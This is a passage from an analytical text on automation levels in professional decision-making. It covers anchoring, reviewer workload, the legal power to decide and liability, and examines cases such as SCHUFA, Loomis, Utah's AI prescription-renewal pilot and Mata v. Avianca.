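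Whether that counts as wrongly rejecting good advice depends on the purpose of sentencing. If the aim is to prevent as much crime as possible for each year of prison, the judges discarded useful information, but if a sentence should also reflect how much blame an immature person deserves, they corrected for something the score leaves out. The score's position on a scale of automation does not settle this question, and it cannot explain why a tool that changed individual sentences had so little effect on the totals.

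The main worry with valuers is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number the person has already seen. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) showed estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, round a house and gave them thick packets of information about it that were identical except for the asking price. In one version of the experiment, agents who saw an asking price of $119,900 valued the house at about $114,000 on average, and those who saw $149,900 valued it at about $15,000 more. Few of the agents named the asking price among the things that had mattered most to them.

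In experiments published in 1997, Julian Diaz III and Andrew Hansz gave professional appraisers another expert's opinion of value. This is closer to giving valuers a computer's estimate than studies of estate agents and asking prices are. Appraisers working in an area they did not know moved towards the other expert's figure. Diaz found no such effect among appraisers working in areas they knew. This supports RICS's worry about centralised desk staff who check AVM figures without local knowledge. The experiments are nearly thirty years old and used a human expert's figure, so somebody should repeat them with AVMs.

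### Four minutes each

Some differences between reviewers can be calculated without an experiment. A radiologist who signs off 120 software-drafted reports in an eight-hour day has an average of four minutes for each. In that time she has to open and examine the images, read the draft, compare it with the images, make any corrections and sign. If meals, phone calls and questions from colleagues take up an hour, the average falls to three and a half minutes.

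She will spend longer on the difficult reports. If there are 12 of them and she gives each 20 minutes, they take half of the eight hours, which leaves an average of two minutes and 13 seconds for each of the other 108.

A colleague at another hospital has an hour for each report and signs off eight a day, so the 120 reports would take her 15 working days. She can read the patient's history, find last year's scan, form her own view before opening the draft, and call the doctor who ordered the scan. Yet both radiologists are at level 5 of the ten-level scale, because the software writes the report and sends it once a person approves it. The AMA's billing categories and the driving standard would not distinguish between them either.

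Suppose the software makes a serious mistake in one report out of 20, so that the 120 reports contain six. If the reviewer catches five, one patient leaves with a wrong report, and if the reviewer catches only one, five patients do. No experiment gives the catch rates for four minutes and for an hour, and they surely depend on the type of scan, since four minutes may be plenty for an X-ray of a finger. But a manager can lower the catch rate by changing the rota to allow less time per report, without changing the software or its level of automation.

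The same arithmetic applies to a valuer with a queue of AVM estimates or an arbitrator with a pile of draft awards. The number of cases handled is also one of the few parts of a reviewer's job that anyone can check from outside. Hospital records can show how many reports a radiologist signed in a day, although a patient cannot know how carefully she thought about a scan.

### Work without a level

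The scales describe three human roles fairly well. On the ten-level scale, the person is an operator at the bottom, an approver at levels 4 and 5, and a monitor from level 6 up. These roles suit a control room, where somebody has already decided what the plant should produce.

Much professional work happens around the decision. A doctor who approves a recommendation to stop a patient's chemotherapy also has to explain it to him, and he may ask why the last scan was not good enough. She can answer if she worked out the recommendation herself, but if she spent four minutes on it, she may only be able to read him the software's reasons. A judge also has to give reasons to the person she is sending to prison. The ten levels include the computer telling its user what it did, but not anyone explaining the decision to a patient or defendant.

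Negotiation does not appear on the scales either, although lawyers spend a lot of time on it. Two solicitors settling a claim for an injured cyclist may both use software that estimates what a court would award. Each still has to judge how badly the other side wants to avoid a trial, and what the cyclist would accept to end the case. The software's level of automation is the same whether a solicitor uses the estimate as a target or keeps it to herself.

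The scales also describe one person working with one machine, while many professionals work in teams. Jamieson and Skraaning met this gap when planning a highly automated nuclear plant. They needed to know whether one crew member or the whole crew should interact with the automation, and whether they should do so openly. They found no useful guidance in the research on levels. An operating theatre has the same problem if only the surgeon can see what the robot is about to do and the anaesthetist is the first to notice that the patient is in trouble.

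Noticing that the question is wrong is perhaps the hardest task to place on a scale, because the four stages begin with gathering information, after somebody has decided what the information is for. A bank may ask what a house would sell for if it were empty, and an automated valuation model (AVM) may estimate that price to within 3%. A valuer who visits may find an elderly tenant with a right to live there for life, in which case the bank could not sell the house for that price. A valuer who only approves the AVM's estimate would have no reason to visit.

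## Who has the power to decide

A level of automation shows whether a person has to approve a machine's proposal, but not who that person is or whether the approval has any legal effect. Many professional decisions also go through several people before they affect anyone.

Suppose a father gives his daughter a flat, and the tax due depends on the flat's value. An automated valuation model (AVM) estimates £300,000. A valuer checks the estimate and signs a report giving it as her own opinion. The father owes no money until a tax officer accepts the report and issues an assessment. He appeals the assessment, and a tribunal lowers the value to £280,000.

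| Power | What it involves | Who has it here |
|---|---|---|
| Producing a result | Working out a figure, a diagnosis or a draft | The AVM |
| Adopting it | Taking the result as one's own, usually by signing it off | The valuer |
| Making it effective | Using a legal power so that the result binds or affects someone | The tax officer |
| Stopping or reversing it | Keeping the result from taking effect, or undoing it afterwards | The tribunal |

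An automated valuation model (AVM) is at level 4 of the ten-level scale when it proposes a figure and a valuer decides whether to use it. The level doesn't depend on whether the valuer is licensed or whether the person affected has a right of appeal. Adopting a result is easy to confuse with putting it into effect, because a judge does both by signing a judgment. A valuer who signs a valuation adopts the figure and becomes answerable for it, but her signature doesn't oblige anyone to pay it. A result can also take effect without anyone adopting it, as when a lender's system relies on an AVM and no valuer sees the case.

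Courts have had to decide which of these powers amounts to "the decision", and their answers have not followed the level of automation.

### A credit score that was a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, began after a lender received negative information from SCHUFA and refused a loan to a woman known as OQ. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to a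 court in Wiesbaden, which referred the matter to the EU court.

The court had to decide whether SCHUFA's scoring fell under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The court held that the scoring met all three conditions where a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The regulation does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automatic. The effect on OQ was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court's findings, banks almost always refuse a loan when the applicant's score is low.

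The court also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The lender could not explain the score to OQ, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated it. SCHUFA could explain it but would have no duty to, since it would not have decided anything.

Article 22 prohibits such scoring unless a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene and challenge the result. Michalsons reports that the case then returned to the German court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether national law authorises the scoring. The court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates the use of scores and not their production.

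On the ten-level scale, a bank employee who sees a score and then chooses counts as the decision-maker. The EU court looked instead at what banks usually do with the score. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, while another asks them about their income and refuses 60. The same score would probably be a decision at the first bank and only evidence at the second. The judgment doesn't set a refusal rate at which a score becomes a decision. It also makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on how its customers use the scores, which SCHUFA may not know.

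### A tax letter that was not

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (Federal Court of Australia, 2018) concerned a letter that looked like a decision. Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late and owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer in Hobart discussed the request with Pintarich and his accountant, then typed some details into a computer template. The system generated a letter and sent it from another office without the officer reading it first.

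In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, which it said included interest. Pintarich gave his bank a copy, borrowed the money and paid on time. In 2016 the tax office agreed to cancel only a very small part of the interest, which left him owing much more. He argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest and could not use it again.

AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the judge who first heard the case thought the letter did not even purport to record a decision about interest. On appeal, all three judges disagreed with him, because they thought the letter's natural meaning was that the payment would settle the whole debt. Two of them still ruled against Pintarich because, in their view, a decision generally requires both a conclusion that somebody has reached by thinking about the matter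 and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had concluded only that Pintarich could have more time to pay. He had not decided whether to cancel the interest, because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much.

The third judge, Justice Kerr, thought the letter was a decision. He would have asked whether the officer was doing his normal job and whether the outside world would take the letter for a decision. He compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it, and signs it without checking. The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair but expected such mix-ups to be rare. Kerr doubted this, because government departments already use automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He thought the expectation that a person has reasoned first may be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". The High Court refused to hear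 a further appeal (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

The judges agreed that the computer had produced the letter and that the officer had the legal power to cancel the interest. They disagreed about whether the officer had adopted the letter as a decision. The majority looked for adoption in the officer's mind, while Kerr thought sending the letter was enough. If the majority's test applied everywhere, a system at level 7 or above could write to thousands of taxpayers without making any decisions, unless a statute provided otherwise. Some statutes do, including the Business Names Registration Act 2011, cited by Kerr, which lets a computer program make decisions that stand as the agency's own. The majority conceded that their test might not suit every legal question, so the status of fully automated decisions remains open.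 *Deliberation and automation*, an article on the case, argues that courts should interpret "decision" in a more flexible and modern way.

### A risk score as one factor

Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in 2013 over a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. He pleaded no contest to stealing a car and guilty to fleeing an officer, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016). His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending by comparing a defendant with similar people. The judge referred to the scores when he sent Loomis to prison. Loomis argued that this had denied him due process because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, so he could not challenge it, and because the program considered his sex.

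In *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected both arguments. The score used public records and Loomis's own answers, which he could have corrected or explained. The court thought that considering sex made the predictions more accurate, since men reoffend more often on average. Most importantly, the sentencing judge had relied on other, independent factors and said he would have passed the same sentence without the score, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*.

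Under the court's limits, a judge may use a score to help decide whether a low-risk offender can avoid prison or whether someone can be supervised safely, but not to determine how severe a sentence should be. Judges must also receive warnings about the program. The passages CloudNine quotes include warnings that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population and that some studies had raised questions about whether it wrongly rates minority offenders as higher risk.

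The rule leaves the authority to sentence with the judge, but it is hard to enforce. A score is useful only if it sometimes changes a sentence, and when it tips a close case, it has determined the result. The evidence that this score made no difference was the sentencing judge's own statement. People often give inaccurate accounts of what influenced them, as the Tucson estate agents did when they seldom mentioned the asking price that had swayed their valuations. A court that took the European approach would have looked at how often Wisconsin judges depart from the scores.

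### Prescriptions in Utah

American law reserves prescribing to licensed people. A pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed to administer it, and each state chooses which professions qualify. The patient can refuse the drug, which also limits the prescriber's power. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would let AI qualify as a prescriber under certain conditions.

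Utah made an exception to its own rules for a prescription-renewal programme run by one company, Doctronic. In January 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce said in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* that this was the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions. A patient picks a drug that a licensed prescriber has already prescribed and answers questions about their health. The software then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug or change a treatment plan. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the pilot covers 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injectables.

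The legal basis is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The agreement allows Doctronic to authorise renewals using its software, and the state's licensing division promises not to take enforcement action over them, but the software itself is not licensed. The permission lasts twelve months and can be extended once, by up to another twelve. Utah cannot waive federal law, so the company also depends on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

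The agreement also covers a doctor who is the "named prescriber" for a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient. The division promises not to discipline doctors merely for being named. A renewal could therefore be issued under the name of a doctor who had never considered it.

Under the plan that Becker's described, doctors review the first 250 prescription renewals in each drug class, and the software then handles that class alone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months after the pilot's launch, stated that a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. News reports, however, often called the pilot autonomous from the start.

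| Power | While practitioners authorise every request | Once the software handles a class of drug alone |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the recommendation | The software | The software |
| Adopting it | The reviewing practitioner | Perhaps nobody, even if a doctor is the named prescriber |
| Making it effective | The practitioner, under an ordinary licence | Doctronic, under its agreement with the state |
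| Stopping it | The practitioner, or a pharmacist who declines to dispense | A pharmacist who declines to dispense |

Between the middle column and the right-hand one, the system rises from about level 5 to level 7. The legal power to decide also passes from a professional to a company, but the change in level does not reflect this.

The state's AI office or Doctronic can end the whole pilot at any time, but Utah's medical licensing board cannot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter of concern in April 2026. They asked the state to suspend the pilot and complained that they had learned of the agreement only after it was made, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The state replied the next day, and the pilot continued. In Fierce Healthcare's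 *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, Zachary Boyd, who directs the AI office, said his department "draws and redraws" the lines of who does what in medicine "all the time".

After five months, the software had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, there were about 87 overcautious referrals and about 65 renewals that a doctor would not yet have approved but that would have gone straight to a pharmacy if the software had been acting alone.

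Some of those 65 patients may have needed only their usual pills. The agreement rate may also be too high, because the doctors judged each case from information the software had gathered and may have been subject to automation bias. In May, the AI office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to patients' existing health records, which would give the software and the reviewers more information.

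*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists further pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that vendors may change a tool significantly after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. The product a state authorised may therefore be substantially different a year later. Doctors also change after they are licensed, but not all at once, as the copies of a tool can.

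### Who may practise law

In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves a short list of legal activities for authorised people and firms. These include conducting litigation and speaking for a client in court. General legal advice is not on the list, so a company doesn't need a solicitor's licence to offer a chatbot that explains tenancy law. Garfield, which helps businesses take debt claims to court, operates as an authorised firm.

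American states restrict much more, and most forbid non-lawyers to give advice tailored to someone's case. In the late 1990s Parsons Technology sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in legal forms such as wills and leases from users' answers to its questions. In 1999 a federal court in Texas ruled that selling it there amounted to practising law without a licence, and banned the sale. Within months the Texas legislature changed its definition of legal practice to exclude software that carries a clear warning that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. An appeal court then lifted the ban, although the program's level of automation had not changed.

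These restrictions concern who may prepare legal work and present it as their own. They do not give lawyers the power to decide a case. That power belongs to the court. In arbitration, the power to decide comes partly from the parties' consent, so if the parties had never agreed to arbitrate, even a human arbitrator's signature would not make the AI arbitrator's draft binding.

### Lending without an appraisal

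A mortgage lender decides whether to lend, and often whether to consult a valuer. American banking regulators require a licensed or certified appraiser for many home loans above $400,000. Below that, a bank can usually rely on a simpler evaluation, which someone without an appraiser's licence can prepare. The regulators' requirement doesn't apply to loans that qualify for sale to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The companies' own rules apply to those loans instead.

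Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both offer appraisal waivers. The lender enters the loan details and a value for the property into Fannie Mae's underwriting software. For a purchase, that value is normally based on the price. If Fannie Mae's data and models support the value and the loan meets its other conditions, it may offer to accept the value without an appraisal. The lender can take the offer or order an appraisal. If it takes the offer, Fannie Mae has agreed to buy the loan based on that value, although no professional has adopted it as an opinion of value.

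In early 2025 the companies raised the maximum loan for these waivers from 80% to 90% of the property's value, for purchases of main and second homes. They could have done this without changing any software. But for an estimate with a forecast standard deviation (FSD) of 10%, and on the same assumptions as in the remortgage example, the chance that the benchmark falls below the loan rises from about 2% to 16%. A waiver records only what a buyer of mortgages was willing to accept, though an owner may think it has confirmed the price of her house.

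Since October 2025, a federal rule has required lenders that use automated valuation models (AVMs) for certain mortgage decisions to have quality controls, including random sample testing and safeguards against data manipulation. Lenders still choose when to use an AVM, subject to other appraisal rules.

### The European duty to oversee

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A nurse competent to recognise that software has ranked a patient too low still lacks the necessary authority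 if a manager must approve any change to the ranking.

High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and helping courts interpret the facts and the law. Much of the AI in medical devices also counts as high-risk. Automated valuation models (AVMs) are less clearly covered, since they assess a house rather than its owner.

None of this applies yet. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and the courts, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices.

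Calero Valdez and colleagues consider human oversight "underdefined" in the Act. They think levels of automation could help developers find where in a task a person can still understand and influence what the system is doing. They also worry that AI could come to dominate decisions that technically remain under human control, especially in medicine. For example, a reviewer might have the formal power to reverse an output but no practical way to judge it.

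### Whether people can do the overseeing

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green objects to laws that rely on a person to review an algorithm's recommendations. He surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made without a person, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them depend on people spotting and correcting bad recommendations, and Green argues from experiments that people mostly cannot do this.

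He thinks that such policies can be harmful as well as ineffective. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If the algorithm then makes a mistake, the agency and the vendor can blame the official for not catching it. The requirement makes the system look legitimate without improving it. *Loomis* fits this description fairly well, since the court responded to doubts about COMPAS by requiring written warnings and trusting judges to limit the weight they gave the score.

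Green would require an agency to show beforehand that using the algorithm is appropriate at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The best reply distinguishes checking every output from reconsidering a few. A radiologist with four minutes per report may catch few errors, but a person who handles complaints has fewer cases and usually more information about each. If OQ was right that SCHUFA's data contained mistakes, she could have pointed them out, whereas a clerk checking hundreds of scores would have had no reason to suspect hers. Reviewing a complaint depends on somebody having the power to reverse the result, and removing the human altogether would leave people with nobody to persuade.

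Defenders of the AI Act can add that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a maker breaks the law if nobody can supervise its system effectively, even if someone is formally assigned to oversee it. On this reading, the duty would keep some systems off the market.

Both points have merit, but neither fully answers Green. Complaints help only people who know that something has gone wrong, and a patient whose scan the software misread may find out too late. The stricter reading of Article 14 depends on somebody measuring whether oversight works, and the article sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Green's demand for evidence beforehand is therefore compatible with a duty of oversight, and would make that duty harder to satisfy by merely signing off. Utah, for instance, could add invented requests for dangerous renewals to the reviewing doctors' queue and count how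 many they refuse.

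## Who is liable when the result is wrong

Suppose software drafts a report on a lung scan, a radiologist approves it, and both miss a tumour. The system is at level 5 of the ten-level scale. If the hospital had let the software send reports without approval, the system would have been at level 7. In either case, a court asks who owed the patient a duty, whether they were careless, whether that caused the harm, and who had agreed to cover the cost. None of the answers depends directly on the level, so liability doesn't automatically move from the radiologist to the software's maker at level 7. Software cannot pay compensation, because it isn't a legal person and owns nothing. If the radiologist is not liable, the patient gets nothing unless another person or company is.

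### Four routes to compensation

| Route | Who pays | What the patient must usually show |
|---|---|---|
| Professional negligence | The radiologist | She owed a duty, fell below the standard of care, and so caused harm |
| Employer's liability for staff | The hospital | An employee was negligent while doing her job |
| Product liability | The software's maker | The product was defective and the defect caused harm |
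| Contract | Whoever made a promise | That party broke a promise the patient can enforce |

In a negligence claim, causation is often harder to prove than carelessness. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's negligent delay cut a man's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected his claim because even prompt treatment would probably not have cured him. If software missed a patient's tumour, the patient's claim could fail for the same reason, even if the mistake was serious.

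The second route, a claim against the hospital, depends on the first, a claim against the doctor. A hospital normally pays for the negligence of its employees, but many American hospital doctors are independent contractors. A patient treated by one of them may still have a claim against the hospital if it presented the doctor as its own. At level 7, with no radiologist in the case, there may be no negligent employee. The patient would have to argue that the hospital itself was careless, for example in buying software that nobody had tested on patients like her. American hospitals have a duty to check doctors' competence before letting them practise, and a lawyer could argue that the same duty applies to software, but it is unclear whether courts would agree.

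Product liability appeals to patients because they do not have to prove that the maker was careless. American courts have mostly hesitated to apply it to medical software, partly because they saw the software as a service that advises a doctor, who then makes the decision. That may be changing. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the maker of a chatbot.

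Under US federal law, a device maker's liability depends partly on how the FDA reviewed the device, regardless of how autonomous it is. In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the strictest FDA procedure, protects a device's maker from most state-law claims about its safety. In *Medtronic v Lohr* (1996), it had denied that protection to the maker of a device cleared through 510(k), the route most medical AI takes. It has not ruled on De Novo devices, which include the retinal-screening system IDx-DR. The maker of a simple pump with premarket approval may therefore have more protection from lawsuits than the maker of software that makes diagnoses by itself.

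Hospitals have contracts with the makers of their software, though patients rarely do. The liability clause in such a contract could affect a hospital's finances more than a change of several levels on an automation scale. If the clause caps the maker's liability at £50,000 and a court orders the hospital to pay an injured patient £2 million, the hospital can recover only £50,000 from the maker. If the maker had instead agreed to cover all claims arising from its software, the maker would bear the loss.

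### Following or rejecting the advice

Lawyers began to work out what a doctor risks by using medical AI when American courts had decided almost no cases on it. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) uses the example of software that recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The paper sets out eight scenarios, based on whether the advice matches the usual dose, whether it is right for her, and whether the doctor follows it.

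| Software recommends | Right for this patient? | Doctor | Result | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose | Yes | Follows | No injury | No |
| Usual dose | Yes | Rejects | Injury | Yes |
| Usual dose | No | Follows | Injury | No |
| Usual dose | No | Rejects | No injury | No |
| Unusual dose | Yes | Follows | No injury | No |
| Unusual dose | Yes | Rejects | Injury | No |
| Unusual dose | No | Follows | Injury | Yes |
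| Unusual dose | No | Rejects | No injury | No |

The system is at level 4 in all eight rows, but the doctor is liable only in the two where she gave an unusual dose and the patient was harmed. The software's recommendation does not affect her liability. She is not liable if she gives the usual dose, even when the software correctly told her that it would not work.

AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes Price and colleagues as concluding that the "safest" legal use of medical AI was as a confirmatory tool. A doctor who uses it only that way will ignore the software whenever it disagrees with normal practice, which is when it could improve her decisions most.

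According to HealthExec, they expected this to change in stages, with doctors able to cite reliance on AI as a defence well before courts made them liable for rejecting it. One reason is that American malpractice law usually protects a doctor who follows a respectable minority of the profession. Doctors who stick to older methods could therefore be protected for years after most colleagues have begun to follow the software.

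The table is simplified. Real advice comes with a probability of being right, and experts may disagree in court about the usual dose. But the basic position has held up so far. AJMC (2026) reported in March that American malpractice law still holds doctors accountable whether or not they used AI.

### What ordinary people think is reasonable

Lay jurors decide many American malpractice cases, and settlements depend partly on what the parties expect jurors to do. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested the four rows of the table in which the patient comes to harm. They recruited a representative sample of American adults in March 2020 and analysed the responses of 1,356 of the 2,060 who finished. Most of the others had failed comprehension checks. Each participant read one version of the ovarian cancer case, in which the usual dose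 was 900 mg every three weeks and the unusual dose was 4,500 mg, and then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added two German samples (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). German judges rely heavily on independent medical experts appointed by the court, so doctors' opinions may matter more there than the public's.

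| What the doctor did | Liable under the 2019 analysis? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the usual dose | No | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted advice to give the unusual dose | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
| Rejected advice to give the unusual dose | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected advice to give the usual dose | Yes | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

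(The paper prints 60.07 for the German doctors' second rating, evidently a misprint. The confidence intervals imply about 6.1.)

Under Price and colleagues' analysis, a doctor who gives an unusual dose on the software's advice faces liability, while one who refuses is safe. Americans surveyed in 2020 rated the first doctor slightly more reasonable than the second. In later samples, the two ratings were statistically equivalent. So the public doesn't seem to share the law's strong preference for standard care, at least when a hospital routinely uses the software.

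The penalty for rejecting advice to give the usual dose also shrank, from 1.9 points among Americans in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. The doctor who rejected that advice gave five times the normal dose, so the low rating doesn't show how much the software's advice mattered by itself. The German doctors gave higher ratings throughout, perhaps because they could imagine being the defendant. Only 248 of them took part, from four academic hospitals, which is too few to establish the smaller differences.

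An average rating of 5.09 doesn't show how many people would have ordered the doctor to pay, and real jurors would also have listened to opposing experts and argued with each other. A radiology experiment published in *NEJM AI* came closer to a verdict by asking people to decide for one side. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) reports that more than 1,300 people considered two cases in which a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest.

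The radiologist missed the bleeding in every version of the brain case. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI, compared with 50% when AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly three-quarters when AI had found it. The experimenters also told some participants about the AI's false omission rate, the share of the scans it clears that are in fact abnormal. This reduced support for the patient from a half to a third in the version where AI had also missed the bleeding. An error rate in a technical manual could therefore help a defence lawyer a lot.

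Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up published in March 2026. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who wrongly found no bleeding on a brain scan that AI had flagged. In one version, she looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. She worked at level 4 in both versions, and her error and the harm to the patient were the same. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty in the first version, compared with 53% in the second.

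A hospital could require two readings, but it would need records to prove that the first took place and would have to pay for the time. A radiologist with four minutes for each report may not have time for both.

Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, worries that radiologists will stop disagreeing with AI because they face too much liability if they overrule it and are wrong. Patients would then have more unnecessary follow-up scans and biopsies. Liability would also reinforce automation bias by giving doctors who are already inclined to follow the machine a legal reason to do so. Mello and Guha (2024) point out in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* that fear of lawsuits can also keep useful software out of hospitals.

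### A maker that accepts liability

In a summary of its policy, the American Medical Association (AMA, 2019) argues that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm. Any person or organisation that requires doctors to use a system in a way that stops them from reducing the risk should, in the AMA's view, bear all the resulting liability. The AMA also thinks makers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage liability for misdiagnosis and system failure. Under the policy as reported by Nashville Medical News, they "must accept this liability".

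This is the only proposal considered here that ties liability fairly closely to a level of automation. It is also the policy of an association of doctors, who would benefit from it, and it does not bind any court. A maker could respond by calling its product assistive and asking a doctor to click "approve". The doctor would then be involved in the decision again, perhaps without knowing any more about the patient than before.

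Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, voluntarily accepts liability for injuries arising from the system and carries malpractice insurance for it. Its founder, Michael Abramoff, told the AMA that doctors are rightly liable for their own medical decisions, but that a family doctor who uses IDx-DR has outsourced the eye examination and should not be liable for how well the system performs.

The maker's promise covers less than it may seem to. It was made for patients who lose some of their sight after the software misses retinopathy in their photographs. The maker would have good grounds for refusing to pay a patient who lost some of her sight after the clinic tested her while she was pregnant, which the conditions of use forbid. The same is true of a patient who was correctly referred but whose appointment the clinic never booked.

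Even the first patient might not win a claim, because one missed diagnosis doesn't prove that the product was defective or that anyone was careless. The system missed about 13% of people with the disease in the main trial, and the FDA authorised it knowing this. Accepting liability settles who answers a claim, but the patient may still have to prove it.

Insurers can price this promise because the system does one task, on one kind of photograph, with a known error rate. A clinical agent that does different tasks, such as reading notes and adjusting prescriptions, would be much harder to insure. The AMA has also become more cautious about leaving doctors out. A 2026 policy requires tools used for purposes such as diagnosis and prescribing to operate at the direction of the treating doctor, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies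 Assert*. A doctor who directs the tool will find it harder to argue that she left the decision to it.

### The lawyer who signs

Courts have been much quicker to deal with AI in filings submitted to them than in hospitals. Judges can check a citation in minutes, and they already had the power to punish lawyers who mislead them.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Roberto Mata sued an airline over a knee injury. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, did legal research with ChatGPT, which invented cases. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading the cases. When the court asked for copies, they supplied texts that ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He said that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that the rules require lawyers to make sure their filings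 are accurate.

LoDuca had done none of the research, but by signing he became responsible for it, just as he would have been if a trainee had made up the cases.

The English High Court reached a similar position in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In the first, a barrister acting for a homeless man had cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI. The court concluded that she had either used it and falsely denied it, or deliberately cited false cases. The judges thought they had grounds to start contempt proceedings but decided not to, and referred her to her regulator. In the second, a claim for about £89 million, 18 of the 45 cases cited were fictitious. The client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it. The solicitor apologised, and the court referred him to his regulator too.

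In the second case, the usual roles were reversed: a layman supplied the law and the professional trusted him, but the duty was the same. Someone who uses a chatbot for research can be at level 2 or 3 on the ten-level scale, completely free to reject its output, and still file something wrong.

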